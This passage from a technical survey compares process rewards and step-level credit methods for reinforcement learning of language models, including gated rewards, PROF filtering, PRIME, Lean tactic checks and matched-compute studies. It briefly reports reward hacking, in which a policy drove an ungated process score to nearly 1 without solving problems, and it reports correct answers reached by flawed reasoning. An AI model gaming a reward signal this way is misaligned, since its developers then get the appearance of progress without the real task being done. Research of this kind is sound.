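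Even with a gate, an imperfect policy can make up for a lower success rate with high process scores, as with the thinking reward for correct traces. A smaller weight on $q$ would reduce this trade-off.

The gated reward raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on coding benchmarks from 50.4% to 58.5%, while outcome-only GRPO raised it to 54.9%. On three math benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.5% with the gated reward and 48.0% without the process reward. Much of the math gain comes from AIME 2024, where the difference is two problems out of 30.

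When Fan and colleagues added $q$ to the reward for all responses, without the gate, $q$ rose to nearly 1 within 50 training steps while coding performance stagnated. Multiplying $q$ by the fraction of tests passed worked better than adding it, but worse than the strict gate. A program that passes most of its tests can still be wrong, so partial credit still lets the policy gain some reward by raising $q$ without solving the problem.

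The *GDPO* experiments give independent support for gating. Reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues then gave the length reward only for correct answers. With their method, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. When one reward is much easier to earn than the other, making the easier one conditional on the harder one can work better than changing its weight.

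### Filtering responses by their step scores

A trainer can also leave step scores out of the reward and use them to choose which responses to train on. Ye and colleagues do this with the process consistency filter, or PROF. It samples more responses than it needs, separates the right ones from the wrong ones, and averages the PRM's scores for each response. Among the right responses, it keeps those with the highest averages. Among the wrong ones, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest averages. It chooses how many to keep from each group so that the two groups are as close in size as possible.

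Suppose a trainer samples eight responses, six of them correct, and keeps four. PROF selects the two correct responses with the highest average step scores and both incorrect ones. GRPO then computes advantages for these four from the outcome reward.

(Anyone who implements the version that ranks wrong responses should check the direction. The published algorithm multiplies their average scores by −1 and then keeps the lowest values, which would select the wrong responses with the highest PRM scores. That contradicts the stated aim.)

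PROF also penalizes responses with only one step or too many steps, so it tends to discard such responses when they are correct. This penalty compensates for using an average score, which doesn't measure whether the response was divided into steps sensibly.

Filtering limits the effect of PRM errors. An error can prevent a correct response from being reinforced or an incorrect one from being discouraged, but it can't give an incorrect response a positive advantage. The policy still has some incentive to raise its PRM scores, because the filter keeps only some of the correct responses. In effect, the filter multiplies the outcome signal by 0 or 1, which changes the objective even though the step scores never enter the reward.

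The aim is to remove lucky successes, which are correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. In 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Claude judged that 26.3% of the correct responses contained flawed reasoning. In one response to a problem about finding a counterfeit coin, Qwen compared coins whose normal weights were already unequal, yet gave the right number of weighings.

Discarding the half of the correct responses with the lowest PRM scores removed 65.9% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the PRM helps modestly. Flawed responses fell from 26% of the correct responses to about 18% of those that remained.

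Ye and colleagues report that PROF's gains are almost 2% larger than those of the baselines with equal compute and numbers of training responses. They also found improvements in reasoning quality, which final-answer accuracy can't measure. A filter suits a PRM that is good enough to compare whole solutions but too unreliable to assign precise amounts of credit.

### Learning step rewards from outcomes

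All these methods use a fixed scorer, which becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from its training data. PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), updates the scorer during training and needs no step labels. The scorer is a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for each token is

$$r_t = c \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

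where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model and $c$ is a scale factor. These rewards are called implicit because nobody trains the model to predict them directly. Instead, the trainer adds them up over a response, converts the sum to a probability with the logistic function, and fits that probability to the verified outcome. The policy's newest responses supply the training data.

PRIME then computes two returns, one by summing the implicit rewards from each token onward and the other from the verified outcome. It subtracts a baseline from each return, computed from the other responses in the group, and adds the results. This is the added-advantages formula from the start of the section, with a step signal learned from the outcomes.

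The running sum of implicit rewards is a potential whose final value is the scorer's log-odds that the answer is correct. By the earlier argument about terminal potentials, PRIME therefore adds a learned estimate of the outcome to the real outcome if the sum isn't discounted. An accurate estimate adds little information about whether a finished response is right, but it spreads credit over tokens and can rank wrong responses by how close to right they look.

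Outcome labels constrain only the total, not how the scorer divides it among tokens. Ye and colleagues similarly object that methods of this kind don't provide accurate process scores. Online updates can correct a scorer once the policy has learned to exploit its errors, but they don't guarantee that a low token reward marks the actual mistake.

### Lean tactics as verified steps

In formal mathematics, a program can check the steps as well as the result. In the proof assistant Lean, each command in a proof, called a tactic, must follow strict logical rules. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses Lean's error messages in place of a PRM.

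Every tactic in a completed proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) applies a similar rule to ordinary mathematical solutions, counting every step after the first incorrect one as incorrect.

With $\varphi_{i,j}$ for the score of tactic $j$ in proof $i$, and $\bar R$ for the fraction of the group's proofs that succeed, the tactic advantage is

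$$A^{\mathrm{tactic}}_{i,j} = \varphi_{i,j} - \bar R.$$

Kim and Yun add this to GRPO's outcome advantage, but only on the first token of each tactic. The usual reason for using a step's last token doesn't apply because the code computes no returns, so they put the number directly on the token that should receive the credit. In Lean, that token is usually part of the command's name, such as "intro" or "apply", which determines much of what follows.

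The scores distinguish sound tactics from faulty ones less than the method's description suggests. If half the proofs in a group succeed, the tactic advantages are +0.5 in a successful proof, −0.55 before the first error in a failed one, and −0.6 from the error onward. A valid tactic in a failed proof therefore gets almost the same penalty as an invalid one. Most of the added signal repeats the outcome, with extra weight on the tokens where the model chooses a tactic.

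The ablations are consistent with this. The table shows the percentage of theorems on two benchmarks that STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover, proved within 64 attempts.

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.2 | 19.0 |
| Same penalty for all tactics in failed proofs | 58.7 | 18.1 |
| No first-error rule | 58.2 | 18.3 |
| Credit on all tokens of a tactic | 57.8 | 18.1 |
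| Credit on the last token | 57.5 | 17.7 |
| Tactic advantages without the outcome | 56.8 | 17.9 |

Removing the distinction between sound and faulty tactics lowered the MiniF2F score by half a point, while moving the credit away from the first token lowered it by 1.4 to 1.7 points. The reported standard deviations are 0.3 to 0.8 points, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. On MiniF2F, the full method improved the original prover's score by 2.5 points, and outcome-only GRPO improved it by 1.2. Neither improved the ProofNet score at 64 attempts.

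Even a perfect check of each tactic measures only whether the tactic is valid, and a prover can apply any number of valid tactics without getting closer to a proof. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get a slightly negative score, so valid tactics that don't help aren't rewarded. The prover still has to learn from the outcome reward which valid tactics are useful.

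## Whether step-level credit pays for its compute

Most comparisons so far gave each method the same number of updates, which leaves out the compute needed to produce the step scores. A PRM has to be run on every response, and estimating a step's value by sampling requires generating many continuations. PURE, for example, matched the performance of training on verified answers in about 30% as many updates, but that figure doesn't include the time spent running the PRM.

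In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) accounted for this compute by comparing methods after equal numbers of generated tokens and equal training time, as well as after equal numbers of updates. They did 1,668 training runs on six models with up to 4 billion parameters, and fixed each study's hypotheses and main comparisons in writing before running it.

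### The price of sampled step values

Each update used eight responses to each of eight MATH problems with numeric answers. The step-level method cut every response at five fixed positions and sampled four continuations from each cut. It credited each segment with the change in the share of continuations that reached the right answer, and added this credit to the response's usual GRPO advantage. This is one-step progress with the current policy as its own prover, so it should help mainly by reducing noise.

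The step-level method needed 20 continuations per response, which took up 91% of all generated tokens. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, it made 50 updates, while outcome-only GRPO made 584. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the step-level method led by 1.5 percentage points after equal numbers of updates. The table gives the difference in accuracy (step-level minus outcome-only) on the other two measures and the results for versions that use less compute.

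| Continuations per cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Two | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One | −6.8 | −2.2 |

Token counts overstate how much time continuations add, because the policy never trains on them and a GPU can generate them in large batches. By these figures, a step-level update with four continuations used about 12 times as many tokens as an outcome-only update but took about four times as long. Comparing methods at equal training time is fairer for anyone who pays by the GPU-hour.

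Sampling four continuations per cut reduced noise little more than sampling one, because randomness in the continuations accounted for only 4% of the update's mean squared size.

The 14.3-point gap also depends on a tight length limit of 380 tokens. The untrained model hit that limit in 73% of its responses, so part of what every run learned was to finish in time. Outcome-only GRPO had far more updates to learn this. With a limit of 768 tokens, which cut off 20% of the initial responses, the gap at equal tokens was 6.6 points.

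Another study used the longer limit and trained four step-level variants for as long as outcome-only GRPO took to use its whole token budget.

| Variant | Accuracy minus outcome-only GRPO |
|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −3.3 |
| One continuation per cut | −1.1 |
| VinePPO-style advantages, four optimizer steps per batch | −1.1 |
| Training on the continuations as well | −5.2 |

None of the four came out ahead, but the two smaller deficits are close to zero. The interval for one continuation runs from −2.8 to +0.5. Training on the continuations was the worst choice because each update took 45 seconds, compared with 6 for outcome-only GRPO.

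Singh and colleagues' result doesn't overturn VinePPO's earlier one. VinePPO had outperformed PPO with a poor critic, and Singh and colleagues kept only VinePPO's advantage formula and reuse of samples.

The deficit at equal tokens recurred on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, at 8 to 10 points over three runs per model. The two Llama models appeared only in experiments on prompt selection, so all the matched-compute evidence on step credit comes from Qwen models.

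### A learned critic and a trained PRM

The closest equivalent to a PRM in the matched-compute studies is a learned critic, which also generates no continuations. The critic is a ridge regression (a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients) that predicts the chance of success from the policy's internal activations at each cut. The trainer refits it on earlier responses at every update.

At equal tokens, using the change in the critic's predicted value as each segment's credit scored 0.4 points below outcome-only GRPO, while using the predicted value as a baseline scored 0.7 points above it. But fitting the critic added almost a quarter to the training time, and at equal time the two versions scored 1.2 and 0.7 points below GRPO, respectively.

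A PRM similarly adds GPU time but no extra tokens, and running a 7-billion-parameter PRM on a small policy's responses may well take more GPU time than fitting a regression. But a PRM can also contribute knowledge that the policy lacks, from human labels or a stronger model. The critic learned only from the policy's own successes and failures, so its results are better evidence of how much compute step-level credit requires than of how much a good PRM helps.

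Singh and colleagues tested a real process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, in a separate study with equal numbers of updates. They used the differences between its scores as credit. With this credit weighted at 0.5, accuracy was 0.9 points below outcome-only GRPO over eight runs, with an interval from −4.9 to +2.4. It was 9.0 points below at a weight of 2 (three runs) and 13.3 points below at a weight of 5 (five runs).

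This is weak evidence against PRMs because the PRM scored each response at fixed token positions instead of at the paragraph breaks it was trained on, and Singh and colleagues had to rebuild its scoring head.

### The weight on step credit

The same study tested the sampled step values at several weights, with 32 updates and a learning rate ten times higher than in the matched-compute runs. It centred the credits within each response to sum to zero, normalized them, and multiplied them by $\alpha$ before adding the outcome advantage.

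| Weight $\alpha$ | Runs | Accuracy minus outcome-only GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 14 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 14 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 6 | −10.5 |
| 5 | 8 | −12.4 |

For the three low weights, the study ruled out differences larger than 3 points in either direction. That margin is wide, since outcome-only training raised accuracy by only 5.6 points. The study could easily have missed a benefit of about one point, like the one at equal updates in the matched-compute study.

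Results on Qwen2.5-7B were similar. No weight produced a larger average gain than outcome-only training, and at weights of 5 and 8, three of five runs finished at least 15 points below their own peak. Two pilots on Phi-4 favored step-level credit, by 9.3 and 8.0 points, but each was a single run.

A separate prover did somewhat better, as *Rewarding Progress* would predict. When a frozen mathematics model wrote the continuations, the lead was 5.1 points in a three-run pilot but only 2.3 points over eight runs. The interval for the eight runs, −0.7 to +5.2, is consistent with either no benefit or a useful one.

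Step credit is also supposed to help when every response to a prompt fails. On a set of problems where 89% of groups had identical outcomes, almost all failures, step credit finished 4.3 points behind over three runs. However, the experiment centred the credit within each response, which removes any preference for one failed response over another, so it didn't test the kind of help that VPPO offers.

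### Which updates need step-level credit

Singh and colleagues also work out what step-level credit can add to a single update. Write $g_{i,t}$ for the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$ in response $i$, and $q_i = \sum_t g_{i,t}$ for its sum over the response. Before clipping and the optimizer, outcome-only GRPO's update is $\sum_i \hat A_i\, q_i$. Let $V$ be the set of all weighted sums of the $q_i$, which contains every update that reweighting whole responses can produce.

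A step-level method gives token $t$ of response $i$ its own weight $w_{i,t}$. Its update lies in $V$ exactly when there is one number $c_i$ per response such that

$$\sum_{i,t}(w_{i,t} - c_i)\, g_{i,t} = 0.$$

One way to satisfy this is to give every token in a response the same weight. The other is for the differences within responses to cancel, which can happen when responses share an opening. In the earlier example, three responses have the same first line, with advantages of +1, −1 and −1 on that line. Replacing each of these with their average, −1/3, changes the token weights but not the update.

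If the token gradients are linearly independent, reweighting whole responses can reproduce a step-level update only when that update uses equal weights within each response. For example, if the eight steps of Responses A and B are treated as eight actions with linearly independent gradients, reweighting the two responses can move the parameters in two independent directions, and step-level credit adds six more.

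Credit that sums to zero over a response can still produce an update outside $V$. For example, if a single response has two tokens with weights of +1 and −1, the update is $g_1 - g_2$, which is not a multiple of $g_1 + g_2$. A shaping reward with a constant total can therefore change an individual update even when its average effect is zero.

The result applies to one batch at a time. Averaged over fresh samples, outcome-only GRPO still follows the gradient of each prompt's success rate, scaled by a positive factor. It can therefore move in directions outside $V$ by sampling different responses, but this takes more updates.

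### Why a well-aligned update can train badly

This algebra suggests a cheap test of a step reward before training on it. Let $h$ be the gradient of expected accuracy and $d$ the step-level update. Split each into a part in $V$ and a part perpendicular to it, marked $\perp$. For a very small step, the benefit of using $d$ instead of only its part in $V$ is proportional to

$$h \cdot d - h \cdot d_V = h_\perp \cdot d_\perp.$$

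The test measures the cosine between $h_\perp$ and $d_\perp$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Since nobody can compute $h$ exactly, Singh and colleagues estimated it from a separate set of continuations. The sampled step values had an average cosine of 0.84. Shuffling the same credits within each response reduced the average to about zero.

The high cosine didn't predict better training. In runs with $\alpha = 5$, the cosine stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 while greedy accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The policy's token entropy nearly tripled, and its KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs.

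A cosine ignores size, so it can't show when the weight on step credit is too large. It also describes one small step from one policy, whereas training takes many steps, each rescaled by Adam. At $\alpha = 4$, real step credit lowered accuracy by 5.2 points from its starting level, while shuffled credit raised it by 2.2. Random errors tend to cancel over many updates, while consistent changes add up and here apparently moved the policy too far, though Singh and colleagues don't establish the exact cause.

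The reference gradient also has a weakness because it came from the same kind of estimate as the reward, with the same cuts and a limit of 200 tokens per continuation. An error common to both, such as one caused by continuations reaching the limit before they finish, wouldn't lower the cosine.

A second test takes noise and cost into account. Suppose the trainer moves the parameters by $\eta u$, where $u$ is a noisy update direction, and $L$ limits how sharply accuracy can curve. The expected gain is at least

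$$\eta\, \mathbb{E}[h \cdot u] - \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\|u\|^2.$$

With the best choice of $\eta$, this equals $1/(2L)$ times

$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[h \cdot u])^2}{\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2},$$

which Singh and colleagues call the gradient's efficiency. Step credit with four continuations was 1.56 times as efficient as outcome-only GRPO per update, but only 0.15 times as efficient per generated token. With two continuations and one, the figures per token were 0.27 and 0.45. That matches the order in which the three versions finished at equal tokens.

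The test predicted the size of the effect less well. The critic that credited changes in value was 1.36 times as efficient per token, from which Singh and colleagues predicted an average lead of 2.0 points during training. The actual lead was 0.2. For all five rewards they checked, the prediction was too high by 0.8 to 1.8 points. The test can therefore rule out a reward that needs a great deal of compute, but it can't confirm a gain of a point or two.

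Gains that small also have to be compared with those from changes that use less compute. Singh and colleagues used a critic to pick prompts that the model was expected to solve about half the time. At equal tokens, this improved Qwen2.5-1.5B by 0.8 points and Qwen3-0.6B by 1.7. The other four models with the same pool of problems did not improve significantly. Outcome-only GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of both gains.

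### A comparison that favours process rewards

*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for step-level rewards. Their own method, ZPPO, puts a stronger model's answers into the prompt and leaves the reward unchanged. Because they were comparing ZPPO with four process-reward methods, they had no obvious interest in making those methods look good.

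PRIME learns its step rewards from outcomes, StepGRPO sets them by rules, PROGRS uses a centred bonus to rank wrong responses, and ProcessThinker samples continuations from each step. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters on questions about images. Every method in the table except ZPPO is GRPO with a buffer that brings back hard prompts, plus at most an added reward or a larger budget. The scores are averages over 10 text, 16 image and 5 video benchmarks.

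| Training | Text, 0.8B | Images, 0.8B | Video, 0.8B | Text, 2B | Images, 2B | Video, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7 | 45.5 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| GRPO, twice the responses and epochs | 28.9 | 45.7 | 50.7 | 47.4 | 59.6 | 61.9 |
| PRIME | 28.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 | 48.1 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| StepGRPO | 30.2 | 47.2 | 49.9 | 47.3 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| ProcessThinker | 30.7 | 47.6 | 50.7 | 47.5 | 60.4 | 61.9 |
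| PROGRS | 29.4 | 46.6 | 50.0 | 47.8 | 59.5 | 61.3 |
| ZPPO | 33.1 | 50.3 | 52.9 | 50.4 | 62.0 | 63.2 |

The process rewards beat ordinary GRPO in all eight image comparisons and seven of eight text comparisons, but in only two of eight video comparisons. The gains were smaller for the larger model. The table gives no measure of variation between training runs, so the smallest differences mean little.

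Lee and colleagues matched the training data and schedule but not the compute, and they list no GPU-hours for the four process methods. In the second row, doubling both the number of responses and the number of passes through the data lengthened GRPO training from 61 to 223 hours with the smaller model and from 69 to 259 with the larger one, on 64 GPUs. No average rose by more than 0.4 points, so extra compute of this kind is unlikely to explain PRIME's lead of 3.1 points on images with the smaller model.

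Different baselines may explain much of the disagreement with Singh and colleagues. In their main study, outcome-only GRPO was still improving fast, from roughly 25% accuracy at update 50 to about 41% at update 584, so using compute for continuations instead of more updates meant giving up substantial gains. In the image experiments, more GRPO training achieved almost nothing, so little was lost by using a different signal. Step-level credit should more easily justify its compute once outcome-only training has levelled off.

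(Singh and colleagues also tested an implicit reward that resembles PRIME's, and it lost 31 points over three runs. But it used the policy itself as the scorer, which PRIME doesn't.)

### Long agent tasks

An agent may take dozens of actions before it gets an outcome reward, so there are more actions to assign credit to. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, estimates that with 100 turns and a yes-or-no reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse than in single-turn reasoning. This figure comes from a rough argument rather than a measurement, but the ratio is plausibly worse for agents.

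Step-level credit can also require almost no extra compute for agents. GiGPO needs no additional attempts, as *TRCA* (2026) notes, so its gains over GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop don't require the hidden compute that sampled continuations do.

*Back to the Definition* (2026) uses a typical budget for such comparisons, with GRPO, GiGPO and two newer step-level methods each making eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per update. This equalizes attempts and roughly equalizes tokens when nothing else generates text. Token counts can still differ because an agent that learns to finish in fewer turns also writes fewer tokens.

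*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adds little compute. It mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for the step, and weights the two by how improbable the agent's chosen text was under its own policy. The trainer already has those probabilities, so the method needs no further attempts or model evaluations. It had the highest average success rate among the methods compared on ALFWorld and WebShop, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

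*Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses the same sampling and optimization settings for both runs in each pair and changes only the advantage calculation, so the comparison isolates the effect of the credit rule.

Compute comparisons need more care when a method uses another model to score steps. *RSPO* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to give agents dense rewards and compares all methods at 150 updates to the final agent. That count leaves out the compute used to train and run the reward model. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches its group-relative runs at 16 tasks with eight attempts each and includes some WebShop runs at a fixed budget. But its shaping also requires the separate work of annotating attempts. Its smallest ALFWorld runs reduce that work by leaving successful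 attempts unannotated.

Step-level credit can harm training even when it takes little compute. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) compares each of its agents with a GRPO baseline trained under the same configuration and budget, across 74 training runs with predictions registered in advance. It reports that dense prediction rewards made GRPO training collapse, and that the way a signal enters training matters more than its content. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) traces a weakness in GiGPO to states that few attempts visit or where the visits are unevenly distributed. Comparing two or three actions takes no extra compute, but the comparison may be too noisy to show which action was better.
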